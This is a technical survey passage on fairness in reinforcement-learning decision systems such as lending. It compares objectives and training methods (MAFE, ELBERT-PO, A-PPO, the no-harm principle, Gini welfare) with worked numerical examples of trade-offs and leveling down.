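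Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, limit the difference between groups' average credit scores after the bank's decisions, rather than the difference between groups' rates. Their *price of fairness* is the largest share of profit that this limit can cost in any population. For a single round of lending, they prove that this price approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero.

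Suppose two groups have the same average score. Group A includes some excellent borrowers, while everyone in group B has a middling score and would probably default. Lending to the excellent borrowers raises group A's average and lending to group B lowers its average, so both increase the gap. If the limit on the gap is close to zero, the bank can hardly lend to anyone. Jabbari and Wang show that the loss of profit can be just as large when the two groups are almost identical, because all the profit may come from the few people who make them different.

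Over many rounds, the price of fairness can become small or even zero. Jabbari and Wang show this for a bank that invests in borrowers by lending to everyone whose score it expects to rise, even at a loss. Scores drift toward the maximum, the gap between groups narrows, and the early losses become small relative to later profits. The limit on the gap must be loose enough to allow for people the bank never lends to. The result also depends on strong assumptions. In one version, everyone the bank invests in has only a tiny chance of default, and in the other, the bank observes many outcomes for each person before updating their score.

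They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with default more common than in the first version. The investing bank reduced the gap and earned more than a bank that maximized immediate profit, and more than two banks that limited the gap at every round, one to zero and one to a small positive value. The cost of fairness therefore depends heavily on whether the bank plans ahead. But the constraint concerns scores, so these figures do not measure what a limit on approval rates would cost.

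Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, compare a constraint on a rate with one on wealth. They simulate lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using census income data in which men start out wealthier. People apply more often when their group is wealthier or has recently received loans. The program penalizes either the gap in true positive rates (equal opportunity) or the gap in average wealth, with a multiplier that rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it is met. These are the results for a learning method that takes the applicants' reactions into account:

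| Objective | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit with equal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit with equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

Requiring equal true positive rates reduced profit by less than 1% but changed little. The program met the requirement early, the multiplier fell to its minimum, and the program then optimized only for profit. Men eventually applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode fell to 1.8%.

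The simulation constantly pushes the groups' wealth apart, so the wealth constraint kept binding and cost about a third of the profit. Palit and colleagues call this trade-off modest, though a bank might disagree. The cost also depends on the learning method. A standard method with the same wealth penalty earned only 0.37 million and left a wealth gap of 745. The simulation makes generous lending look safer than it is, because a borrower who defaults loses no wealth. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so lending more to the poorer group could leave it worse off.

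## Combining direct rewards, rates and fairness penalties in one objective

A limit on the gap doesn't determine how high the groups' rates should be. A bank that approves 5% of each group's applications meets the limit, and so does one that approves 60%. A designer who wants many approvals and a small gap can add the overall approval rate to the bank's profit and subtract a fairness penalty. The program then has three goals, which can conflict.

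This is a multi-objective reinforcement learning problem, in which each policy has several results, such as profit, approval rate and fairness gap.

### The Pareto frontier and weighted sums

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Moving from one of them to another always worsens at least one objective. The frontier usually contains many policies, and its definition gives a designer no basis for choosing among them.

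Scalarization chooses a policy by turning each list of results into one number, most often a weighted sum. If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest sum is always on the frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some policies on the frontier can fail to have the highest sum under any weights. Suppose there are two objectives and three policies, P with results (1, 0), Q with (0, 1) and R with (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. With positive weights that add up to 1, R always scores 0.4, while the better of P and Q scores at least 0.5. So no weights select R, although it is the only policy with results above zero on both objectives.

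Missing R is no loss if the designer can toss a coin between P and Q before each episode, because the average result is then (0.5, 0.5), which beats R on both objectives. This holds for MAFE, which computes rates and gaps within each episode and then averages them. It fails for ELBERT, because choosing by coin toss between two policies that each have no gap can produce a large gap. With ELBERT's measure, a weighted sum can therefore miss good policies that no coin toss between other policies can match.

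### The terms of MAFE's objective

In the 2026 revision of *MAFE*, which Lazri and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, all the decision-makers in a simulation share one objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_t \gamma^t N_{j,t}}{\sum_t \gamma^t D_{j,t}}\right] - \sum_m \beta_m\,\mathbb{E}\big[B^{(m)}\big]$$

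Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the decision-makers' neural networks, and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The first sum contains the direct rewards $r_{i,t}$, such as the bank's profit at each step. The second contains the rate-based rewards, which are rates for the whole population. The third contains the fairness penalties, where $B^{(m)}$ is the gap between groups on measure $m$. In lending, the objective has six terms: profit, the overall approval rate, minus the overall default rate, and penalties for the gaps in approval rates, waiting times and default rates.

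Unlike a weighted sum of rewards, a weighted sum of ratios is not a sum over time steps. If the approval rate has a weight of 1, each approval adds 1/100 to the objective when the episode ends with 100 applications and 1/1,000 when it ends with 1,000, and the bank has to decide before anyone knows the total. Approving someone from group 1 narrows the gap between groups if group 1 ends the episode behind, but widens it if group 1 ends ahead. No fixed reward per approval can reproduce these effects, so the objective as a whole has no ordinary Bellman equation, although its profit term does.

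### Scale and weights

Profit can reach thousands of dollars, while an approval rate lies between 0 and 1. If a designer adds the two, raising the approval rate from 0% to 100% adds only as much to the objective as one dollar of profit.

To put the terms on a common scale, Lazri and colleagues divide the bank's profit by 89,000, the insurer's by 720 million and the employer's by 600,000 when they study the trade-off between rewards and fairness. They leave proportions as they are. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 then splits the weight between $K$ rewards and $M$ fairness penalties:

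$$\alpha_k = \frac{\lambda}{K}, \qquad \beta_m = \frac{1 - \lambda}{M}$$

The objective includes only the rewards at $\lambda = 1$ and only the penalties at $\lambda = 0$. Lending has three rewards and three penalties, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives every term a weight of 1/6.

Even with equal weights, choosing the divisor for profit is part of choosing the weights, because it sets how much profit the other terms are worth. Here the divisor is 89,000, so one percentage point of the approval rate is worth 1% of that, or 890 in profit. If the designer had divided profit by 178,000 instead, one point would be worth 1,780.

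The trade-offs implied by the weights can be hard to defend once a designer works them out. In healthcare, mortality per person and the insured rate have the same denominator, so equal weights make preventing one death worth as much as insuring one person for one time step. Scaling every term to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't fix this, because mortality in practice varies over only a tiny part of that range.

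### Leveling down

A fairness penalty with too much weight can lead a bank to stop lending. Suppose a bank can choose among three policies, and two groups send in the same number of applications. Policy A earns the most but has a large approval gap between the groups, B earns a little less with a small gap, and C approves nobody.

| Policy | Normalized profit | Overall approval rate | Gap | Profit − 20 × gap | Profit + rate − 20 × gap |
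|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing profit alone selects policy A. Maximizing profit minus 20 times the approval gap selects policy C, which refuses everyone and so has no gap. Adding the overall approval rate to this objective selects policy B.

The groups' approval rates are 20% and 40% under A, 42.5% and 47.5% under B, and 0% for both under C. Moving from A to C is *leveling down*, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Here, both groups end up worse off. C is still not Pareto-dominated, because A and B both have larger gaps between the groups.

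Even without the approval rate in the objective, a smaller penalty weight would have selected B. If the objective is profit minus $\beta$ times the gap, A scores highest when $\beta$ is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 14, and C when it is above 14. Adding the approval rate with a weight of 1 raises the upper threshold from 14 to 23. This makes the objective less sensitive to a badly chosen penalty weight, but a $\beta$ of 30 would still select C.

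A rate term can also fail to prevent leveling down when the bank keeps lending. Write $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ for the lower and higher of the two groups' approval rates. With equal numbers of applications, the overall rate is their average, so a rate with weight $\alpha$ and a gap with weight $\beta$ contribute

$$\alpha\,\frac{q_{\text{low}} + q_{\text{high}}}{2} - \beta\,(q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{2} + \beta\right) q_{\text{low}} + \left(\frac{\alpha}{2} - \beta\right) q_{\text{high}}$$

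If $\beta$ is more than half of $\alpha$, the higher rate has a negative weight, and refusing people in the better-off group improves the score. Equal weights, which Lazri and colleagues use in most of their experiments, meet this condition. At $\alpha = \beta = 1$, approval rates of 40% and 80% contribute 0.2 to the score, while rates of 30% and 30% contribute 0.3. Unless the other terms outweigh this difference, the policy that approves fewer people in both groups will score higher.

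To avoid rewarding leveling down, the designer can keep the gap's weight at or below half the rate's weight. If the groups submit different numbers of applications, the limit is instead the rate's weight multiplied by the better-off group's share of all applications. When that group is a small minority, even a light penalty can reward leveling down.

### The no-harm principle

In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) design an objective to respect the *no-harm principle*. This principle, which they take from Martinez and others, is that a program should not lower one group's outcomes for the sake of equality unless another group gains. In their lending example, the outcome is a group's credit score.

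Their reward has three parts: the lender's profit, the sum of the two groups' scores, and a reward for equality. For the last part, the program keeps a running total of the difference between the groups' scores and receives a reward whenever its absolute value shrinks. Over an episode without discounting, these rewards add up to minus the final difference, plus a constant. The full objective is then, apart from that constant,

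$$\lambda_D\,\eta + \lambda_Q\,(Y_0 + Y_1) - \lambda_F\,|Y_1 - Y_0|$$

where $\eta$ is profit and $Y_g$ is group $g$'s credit score summed over the episode.

Blandin and Kash recommend setting $\lambda_Q = \lambda_F$. They prove that the disadvantaged group then ends up no worse off than under a policy that maximizes only profit. The sum of any two numbers minus their absolute difference is twice the smaller number, so with equal weights the objective is profit plus a bonus for the lower of the two groups' scores. The new policy cannot earn more than the profit-maximizing one, so to do at least as well on the whole objective, its lower score must be at least as high. The disadvantaged group has the lower score under the profit-maximizing policy, so its score cannot fall under the new one.

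This argument does not depend on credit scores. Under ELBERT's definition of a rate, a designer gets the same protection by adding both groups' approval rates to the profit and subtracting the gap between them with the same weight. The advantaged group lacks this protection, but it can lose only if the other group gains. If $\lambda_Q$ is larger than $\lambda_F$, Blandin and Kash guarantee only that at least one group is not harmed.

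The proof compares the groups' expected scores, while the program's rewards depend on the scores in each episode. If each group is ahead in some episodes, the gap between expected scores can differ from the gap within episodes, just as ELBERT's gap differs from MAFE's. The program may then lower both groups' expected scores to reduce the gap within episodes. The guarantee holds if the disadvantaged group is behind in every episode under the profit-maximizing policy. Even then, it only protects a group from being treated worse than under that policy, and a profit-seeking bank might already treat the group very badly.

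Blandin and Kash tested their objective in a small simulation with two loan decisions per episode and three possible credit scores. They compared it with a constraint adapted from Wen and colleagues, which requires that, among people who started out likely to repay, average scores differ by at most 0.05 between groups. In one of the simulation's three versions, repaying a loan uses up so much of a disadvantaged borrower's resources that their credit score falls.

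The constraint lowered both groups' average scores in all three versions. In the version where repayment hurts disadvantaged borrowers, it also didn't reduce the overall difference between the groups, because it left out people who were unlikely to repay. With equal weights on its three parts, Blandin and Kash's objective raised both groups' scores in every version and gave up less profit than a policy that maximized only the lower group's score. The simulation was small enough to compute the best policies exactly. If training finds only an approximately optimal policy, that policy can cause some harm, up to a limit proportional to the error.

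### The decision-makers in MAFE

Lazri and colleagues test their combined objective on the three MAFE simulations, which have the following decision-makers.

| Simulation | Decision-makers | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | An admissions office sets the minimum score for approval, a disbursement office orders the queue of people waiting for their money, and a debt office adjusts repayments | The bank's profit |
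| Healthcare | An insurer sets premiums, a hospital orders the queue for beds, and a central planner divides a budget among premium subsidies, public health, hospitals and savings | The insurer's profit |
| Education | A university admissions office selects students, a budget office funds scholarships, mentoring, staff and buildings, an employer sets salaries, and a central planner funds schooling, the university and incentives to employ disadvantaged people | The employer's profit |

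Each decision-maker, or *agent*, has its own data and actions. The employer, for example, can use a person's university grades, which don't exist yet when the admissions office decides.

The simulated people come from real data, including loans from LendingClub and answers to an American health survey from 2014 to 2016. Lazri and colleagues resampled the data to widen the differences between groups, so the gaps in the simulations are not estimates of real gaps.

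Before any policies were trained, interventions were tested one at a time, with everything else held fixed, to check that the agents' actions could make a difference. More hospital beds, universal insurance and unlimited public health spending each improved health outcomes. Debt relief of 20% improved borrowers' qualification scores, and scholarships and mentoring raised graduation rates.

### Training with and without the additional terms

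In their main experiment, Lazri and colleagues compared three objectives: direct rewards only, direct rewards with fairness penalties, and direct rewards with both fairness penalties and rates. All terms within an objective were weighted equally. They trained the policies with a version of the cross-entropy method, which tries many random variations of a policy and moves toward the best ones. Each training run had 40 rounds of 100 episodes.

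Training on the objective with all three kinds of terms steadily improved all of them. The other two objectives often gave less stable results. In education, training on direct rewards alone first lowered the combined rates, which then recovered only to about their starting level. In lending, the combined rates leveled off much lower when the objective left them out. A bank that maximizes profit and closes gaps may therefore not approve many people or avoid defaults, which is why the objective includes the overall rates.

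In healthcare, the choice of objective mattered less. Lazri and colleagues explain that the insurer earns most when many people have insurance and few of them fall ill, so pursuing profit also improves the rates.

The paper describes normalizing the terms for its study of trade-offs but not for this comparison. They were probably normalized here too, since adding terms between −1 and 1 to a profit in the tens of thousands could otherwise hardly have changed the lending results so much.

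### The frontier between rewards and fairness

Lazri and colleagues trained policies at evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ and plotted the combined reward against the combined fairness penalty, averaging each point over three training runs. They found only a slight trade-off between reward and fairness in all three simulations. Rewards fell substantially only when fairness had much more weight than the rewards.

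The example with policies A, B and C shows the same pattern. If profit and the approval rate share the weight $\lambda$ and the gap has the remaining weight, B scores highest whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.08. Below that, approving nobody scores highest. With no weight on rewards, approving everybody and approving nobody score the same, since both close the gap.

Lazri and colleagues also report that some weight on fairness can raise the rewards by steering training away from poor solutions. This is possible only because the training method does not always find the best policy. If it did, training on rewards alone would produce rewards at least as high as any other objective. The measured frontier therefore depends partly on how well the method searches, and the true trade-off could be larger or smaller.

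The combined scores can also hide changes in their parts. A policy's total reward can stay the same while profit falls and the approval rate rises, so a slight overall trade-off doesn't mean that fairness costs the bank little profit.

### One learning agent or several

In the lending simulation, Lazri and colleagues tested whether it helps to train all three offices together. They began with a fixed policy that put the queue for loan money in random order, which gave both groups the same average wait. They then set the other two offices' decisions by searching over possible values. The best minimum score for approval was 0 for both groups, so the bank approved everyone. The best debt relief settings were 12% for the advantaged group and 18% for the disadvantaged group.

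They then trained one office at a time while the other two followed the fixed policy, and finally trained all three together. Training improved on the fixed policy, and training all three together gave the highest score on the objective with six equally weighted terms.

In principle, a program that controls three decisions can do at least as well as one that controls a single decision, because it can leave the other two unchanged. The result shows that training could use this extra control even though it had many more possibilities to search. It doesn't show what would happen if the offices had different interests, because all the experiments use a single shared objective, which Lazri and colleagues name as a main limitation.

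### The lender that approved nearly everyone

When all terms had equal weight, the admissions office in the lending simulation gradually lowered its minimum score until it approved nearly all applicants, which is the opposite of leveling down. This policy scores well under the objective because approving everyone gives the highest possible overall approval rate and no gap in approval rates. That maximizes two of the six terms, while profit is only one of the other four.

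Approving more people would normally lead to more defaults, which could bankrupt the bank. The debt office learned to give enough relief to avoid widespread defaults without giving up too much profit, and it kept the default rates of the two groups similar. The outcome depends on both offices, so a lender that couldn't ease repayments might have had to refuse more people.

The objective has no term for borrowers' credit scores, so it is less clear whether this policy is good for them. In MAFE, a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 100 points and a default lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above one half. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the chance must be above two thirds. Lending to someone with a 55% chance of repaying raises their expected score by 10 points in MAFE but lowers it by about 26 in Liu and colleagues' simulation.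 MAFE's assumptions therefore make generous lending look better for borrowers than Liu and colleagues' assumptions do.

Among the healthcare agents, the insurer set premiums near the maximum of 1,000 dollars, and the central planner spent part of its budget subsidizing them so that people could still afford insurance. The planner spent the largest share on public health, which prevents illness. Because the objective rewards the insurer's profit but includes no cost for the planner's spending, subsidizing high premiums turns public money into profit and raises the score. A designer who considers this wasteful would have to add the cost of the subsidies as another term.

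In education, the university's budget office at first spent much of its money on staff salaries and later shifted spending to scholarships and mentoring. The employer lowered average salaries in the first half of training and raised them in the second. Lazri and colleagues attribute the reversal to better student performance and to the planner's incentives for employing disadvantaged people.

### Choosing a policy after training

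With fixed weights, the designer must decide how much profit a smaller gap is worth before knowing which combinations of profit and gap are possible. Training a separate policy for each set of weights avoids this but takes a lot of computing time. A single MAFE run takes two to three days, so three runs for each of eleven values of $\lambda$ would take 66 to 99 days one after another, though they can run in parallel.

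*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) treats each fairness criterion as a separate objective. Each criterion is the negative of a difference in treatment, scaled to lie between −1 and 0, where 0 means perfect fairness. The framework learns policies with different trade-offs, and the people responsible for the decision choose one.

The framework was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, a program hires a team from a pool of applicants that resembles the Belgian population. In the other, it decides which credit card transactions need an extra security check, without burdening customers from some continents more than others. The resulting policies were fairer and performed only slightly worse.

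Neither fairness between groups nor fairness between similar individuals guaranteed the other. With separate objectives, the people choosing a policy can see such conflicts, which a single total would hide. They can also see leveling down, as when a program gets a perfect score for equal hiring rates by hiring nobody, because its poor performance appears next to that score.

Cimpean and colleagues measure fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions, because comparing each new person with everyone who came before would take too much computation. This is mainly a problem for fairness between individuals, since running totals are enough to calculate a gap between groups.

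Another approach trains a single neural network for all possible weights. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) give the network the weights as an extra input and vary them randomly during training. A user can then enter any weights and get a matching policy without retraining.

In place of an ordinary weighted sum, they use the *generalized Gini welfare function*, which sorts the results from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

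$$\phi(u) = \sum_i w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > 0$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest result, $u_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, approval rates of 40% and 80% score 0.52, and rates of 30% and 30% score 0.30. All the weights are positive, so lowering a group's rate always lowers the score, even if it narrows the gap between groups. If two groups have equally many applications, the score with these weights equals the overall approval rate minus 0.2 times the gap.

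Siddique and colleagues prove that, when policies can act at random, at least one policy with the highest Gini score also has the highest ordinary weighted sum for some choice of weights. This can fail without randomness. In the example with policies P, Q and R, Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give R a score of 0.4 and the other two 0.1, but no ordinary weighted sum selects R. Tossing a coin to choose between P and Q gives expected results of (0.5, 0.5) and a Gini score of 0.5, which is higher than R's.

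The researchers tested three versions of their method on three tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting resources in a grid, and advertising seven products. Their methods had higher Gini scores than three existing methods in all three tasks. The version that kept track of past rewards and could act at random did best. When the researchers entered weights that the network had not seen in training, the otter and abalone populations stayed more balanced than under an existing method that uses ordinary weighted sums.

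The objectives in these tests are totals, such as the number of products sold. To handle approval rates, the network would have to estimate approvals and applications separately, as Welfare Q-learning would.

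## Learning a policy when the objective contains ratios

A program has to estimate approvals and applications separately because the Bellman equation holds for each total but not for the rate. The approvals expected from now on are those expected at this step plus those expected afterwards, and the same goes for applications. Rates do not add this way. Suppose the bank approves the only applicant at the current step and will approve half of all later applications. If there are 2 later applications, the rate from now on is 2/3, or 67%. If there are 100, it is 51/101, or about 50%. The current reward and the later rate are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give the correct rate in both.

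Linear programs avoid this problem in small simulations. In larger simulations, a neural network has to represent the policy, and the designer needs another way to improve it.

### The gradient of a rate

A neural network's decisions depend on many adjustable numbers. *Policy gradient* methods estimate how the expected return would change if each number changed slightly, and then adjust all of them in the direction that raises the return fastest. This direction is the gradient, $\nabla \eta$. For an ordinary total, leaving discounting aside, it is

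$$\nabla \eta = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the *advantage* of the action, which is the expected return after taking it minus the policy's average return from the same state. Following the gradient makes actions with positive advantages more likely. The Bellman equation lets a program estimate advantages from the current reward and the values of the current and next states.

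ELBERT's objective for two groups is the profit minus a weighted squared gap, $J = \eta - \alpha(q_1 - q_2)^2$, where each rate $q_g$ is the expected numerator total $\bar N_g$ divided by the expected denominator total $\bar D_g$. Xu and colleagues show that its gradient contains only gradients of ordinary totals. The quotient rule gives the gradient of one rate:

$$\nabla q_g = \frac{\nabla \bar N_g}{\bar D_g} - \frac{\bar N_g \nabla \bar D_g}{\bar D_g^2} = \frac{1}{\bar D_g}\left(\nabla \bar N_g - q_g \nabla \bar D_g\right)$$

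The chain rule then carries this through the squared gap:

$$\nabla J = \nabla \eta - 2\alpha (q_1 - q_2)(\nabla q_1 - \nabla q_2)$$

Each total on the right has its own advantages, which measure the effect of an action on approvals or applications instead of profit. Write them as $A^N_{g,t}$ and $A^D_{g,t}$. Replacing every gradient with the matching advantage gives the *fairness-aware advantage*:

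$$A^{\text{fair}}_t = A_t - 2\alpha(q_1 - q_2)\left[\frac{A^N_{1,t} - q_1 A^D_{1,t}}{\bar D_1} - \frac{A^N_{2,t} - q_2 A^D_{2,t}}{\bar D_2}\right]$$

A program can use this number in place of the ordinary advantage. Squaring the gap in the objective is convenient because the absolute gap has no gradient at zero.

### A worked example

Suppose group 1 has 40 approvals from 100 applications and group 2 has 60 from 100. The gap $q_1 - q_2$ is −0.2, so the factor $-2\alpha(q_1 - q_2)$ is $0.4\alpha$. Dividing this factor by group 1's 100 applications gives the value of one approval in that group, $0.004\alpha$. Multiplying that value by minus the group's approval rate, −0.4, gives the value of one application, $-0.0016\alpha$. For group 2, an approval has a negative value and an application has a positive one.

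| One more expected | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|
| Approval in group 1 | $+0.004\alpha$ |
| Application from group 1 | $-0.0016\alpha$ |
| Approval in group 2 | $-0.004\alpha$ |
| Application from group 2 | $+0.0024\alpha$ |

One fewer expected application from group 1 is therefore worth $0.0016\alpha$. Direct calculation confirms this. With 40 approvals from 99 applications, the squared gap falls from 0.04 to 0.0384. With 41 approvals from 100 applications, it falls to 0.0361. This is a change of 0.0039 rather than the gradient's 0.004, because a gradient is accurate only for small changes.

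These values let a program weigh fairness against profit in a single decision. Suppose that approving an applicant from group 1, compared with the policy's average in that state, raises the group's expected approvals by 0.6 and its expected later applications by 0.5, and lowers expected profit by 1 dollar. The fairness part of the advantage is $0.6 \times 0.004\alpha - 0.5 \times 0.0016\alpha = 0.0016\alpha$. This exceeds the lost profit, making the total advantage of approval positive, if $\alpha$ is above 625.

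The values change as the policy improves. If the rates reach 49% and 51%, an approval in group 1 is worth $0.0004\alpha$, a tenth of its earlier value, so the squared penalty has less effect as the gap shrinks. An approval is also worth more in a smaller group. If group 1 had 4 approvals from 10 applications, one more approval would be worth $0.04\alpha$, because it would move the group's rate ten times as far.

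### Proximal policy optimization

Estimates from one batch of episodes are reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the batch. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common training method, therefore limits how far the policy has an incentive to move after each batch. Let $R_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

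$$\min\big(R_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(R_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an applicant whom the old policy approved with a probability of 50%. If approval has a positive advantage, raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 60%, and further increases bring nothing. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 40%.

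ELBERT's training method, ELBERT-PO, is PPO with the fairness-aware advantage. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the profit, supply and demand.
2. Average the totals over the batch and calculate the rates.
3. Estimate the separate advantages, using one value network for profit and two for each group.
4. Combine them into the fairness-aware advantage and update the policy with PPO.
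5. Refit the value networks to the recorded totals.

The program trains five value networks alongside the policy when there are two groups, and eleven when there are five. Each advantage covers the rest of the episode, so it includes the effect of today's loan on who applies later.

The derivation works for any smooth function of expected totals. For equalized odds, for example, the designer subtracts two squared gaps from the objective. The derivation does not work for MAFE's rates and gaps, because they are calculated within each episode and then averaged. Like other gradient methods, ELBERT-PO can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be better.

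### The smoothed gap

With more than two groups, ELBERT's gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, so only two groups affect it at any moment. If five groups have rates of 0.30, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.70, the group at 0.31 has no effect on the gradient until the group at 0.30 overtakes it. The overtaken group then abruptly replaces the other in the gradient.

Xu and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations:

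$$b^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_g e^{\beta q_g} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_g e^{-\beta q_g}$$

The parameter $\beta$, called the temperature, controls how closely the smoothed gap follows the true gap. At $\beta = 20$, the smoothed gap for the five rates above is 0.46, while the true gap is 0.40. The two lowest groups now share nearly all of the upward pressure, with 54% on the group at 0.30 and 45% on the group at 0.31. The two highest groups share the downward pressure in the same way.

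For $M$ groups, the smoothed gap is never below the true gap $b$ and never far above it:

$$b \le b^{\text{soft}} \le b + \frac{2 \log M}{\beta}$$

With five groups and a temperature of 20, the error is at most $2 \times 1.61/20$, or about 0.16. It reaches this maximum when all the rates are equal, so the smoothed gap is then about 0.16 even though the true gap is zero. Equal rates still minimize the smoothed gap, so the error doesn't push training away from equality. But a designer has to calculate the true gap to know how fair the policy is.

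In a simulation with five groups, Xu and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 left a relatively large gap. The error bound at that temperature is 3.2, which is more than the largest possible gap between proportions, 1. Temperatures of 20 and 100 led to the same final gap, but at 100 the gap fell slightly more slowly at first and the reward was less stable.

### A-PPO and the other baselines

ELBERT's main competitor came from Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. Their method, A-PPO, also changes the advantage but uses the gap measured so far, $\Delta_t$, and a tolerated gap $\omega$:

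$$A'_t = w_0 A_t + w_1 \min(0,\ \omega - \Delta_t) + w_2 \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1})$$

The last term applies only when the gap is above the tolerated gap $\omega$. If $\omega$ is 0.05 and an action widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.12, the two penalties are $0.05\,w_1$ and $0.02\,w_2$. If the action narrows the gap to 0.08, only the first penalty remains. Yu and colleagues took the idea from control theory, where engineers keep a system stable by making a measure of error shrink at every step.

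A-PPO was designed to avoid a penalty in the reward, because the penalty's weight can build questionable assumptions into the policy and the program may find ways to exploit the penalty. But A-PPO still has three weights and a threshold to tune. Its first penalty is the same for every action in a given state, so adding it to the advantage doesn't change the expected policy gradient. In theory, only the second penalty steers the policy, apart from side effects of clipping. Xu and colleagues object that the second penalty covers only the next step. A decision that widens the gap now counts as a violation even if it narrows the gap much more later.

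Yu and colleagues tested A-PPO on incident monitoring, lending and vaccination, and reported higher utility and smaller fairness violations than earlier strategies in all three. They compared it with two other versions of PPO: G-PPO, which maximizes reward alone, and R-PPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step where the gap so far exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues also used both as baselines.

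### ELBERT's results in 2024

Xu and colleagues compared ELBERT-PO with these three methods in the same kinds of simulation.

| Simulation | Decision | Rate for each group | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approve or refuse one applicant at a time | Approved good borrowers divided by all good borrowers | Change in the bank's cash |
| Vaccination | Vaccinate at most one person in a social network at each step | Vaccinations divided by new infections | Share of people who are not infected |
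| Attention allocation | Divide 30 units of attention among five sites | Incidents discovered divided by all incidents | Minus the number of missed incidents |

In the lending experiment, two groups apply equally often, but group 2 starts with lower credit scores. ELBERT-PO reached a final gap of 0.02 in true positive rates while keeping the bank's reward high. This gap was more than 75% below those of R-PPO and A-PPO and 87.5% below that of G-PPO, which implies a G-PPO gap of about 0.16. The penalty was 200,000 times the squared gap, so a gap of 0.16 would incur a penalty of 5,120 units of reward, compared with 80 for a gap of 0.02.

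In vaccination, ELBERT-PO had a gap of 0.01 and earned as much reward as G-PPO. R-PPO matched the gap but earned much less reward, while A-PPO's gap stayed relatively large. In attention allocation, the only one of the three with more than two groups, ELBERT-PO had the smallest gap and the highest reward. Part of the improvement came from changes in the denominators, which the next section examines.

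The vaccination and attention results come from simulations that Xu and colleagues made harder. In the original vaccination simulation, recovered people could not fall ill again, and ELBERT-PO, R-PPO and A-PPO all reached almost the same low gap, although ELBERT-PO earned the highest reward. In the harder version, recovered people can become susceptible again. In the original attention simulation, with 6 units of attention to divide, even G-PPO had a gap of only about 0.05, and no method did noticeably better. In the harder version, incidents at neglected sites multiply much faster than attention can reduce them.

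It is reasonable to change a test that doesn't separate the methods, and Xu and colleagues report both versions. But the results show only that ELBERT-PO can have a large advantage, not that it usually does. The tuning may also have favored ELBERT-PO. They raised its penalty weight from 10 to 50 for the harder vaccination simulation and from 50 to 20,000 for the harder attention simulation, but they appear to list the same A-PPO settings for both versions. This concern doesn't apply to the lending result, because they did not make that simulation harder.

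A larger penalty weight usually reduced the gap, though each increase helped less, and made the reward grow more slowly during training. When the weight was too large, the gap could widen again, perhaps because the penalty made training unstable. A larger weight raised the final reward in lending, raised it slightly in the harder attention simulation, made no difference in the original one, and lowered it in both versions of vaccination. Where the reward rose, training without the penalty must have failed to find the best policy, as sometimes happened in MAFE.

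### Later work

ELBERT's lending experiment relies on knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank cannot know. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) addresses this problem. If a bank calculates the true positive rate using only the loans it granted, the rate is 100% for both groups and the gap between them is always zero.

The bank can instead train a model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid, but the model's errors distort the measured gap. Suppose the bank approves 30 good borrowers and refuses 20. Its true positive rate is 30/50, or 60%. If the model predicts that only 10 of those 20 would have repaid, the measured rate is 30/40, or 75%. A program that minimizes the measured gap could exploit such errors without treating anybody better.

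Valdrighi and colleagues limit both the measured gap and the distortion from the model's errors. They estimate those errors from applicants the bank accepted in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. Their training method also encourages the bank to lend to some applicants it would otherwise refuse, so that it can learn more about them. In partly synthetic simulations, their method came close in both fairness and performance to a program that knew every applicant's true outcome. Their constraint applies to the gap at every step, whereas ELBERT pools the counts across steps.

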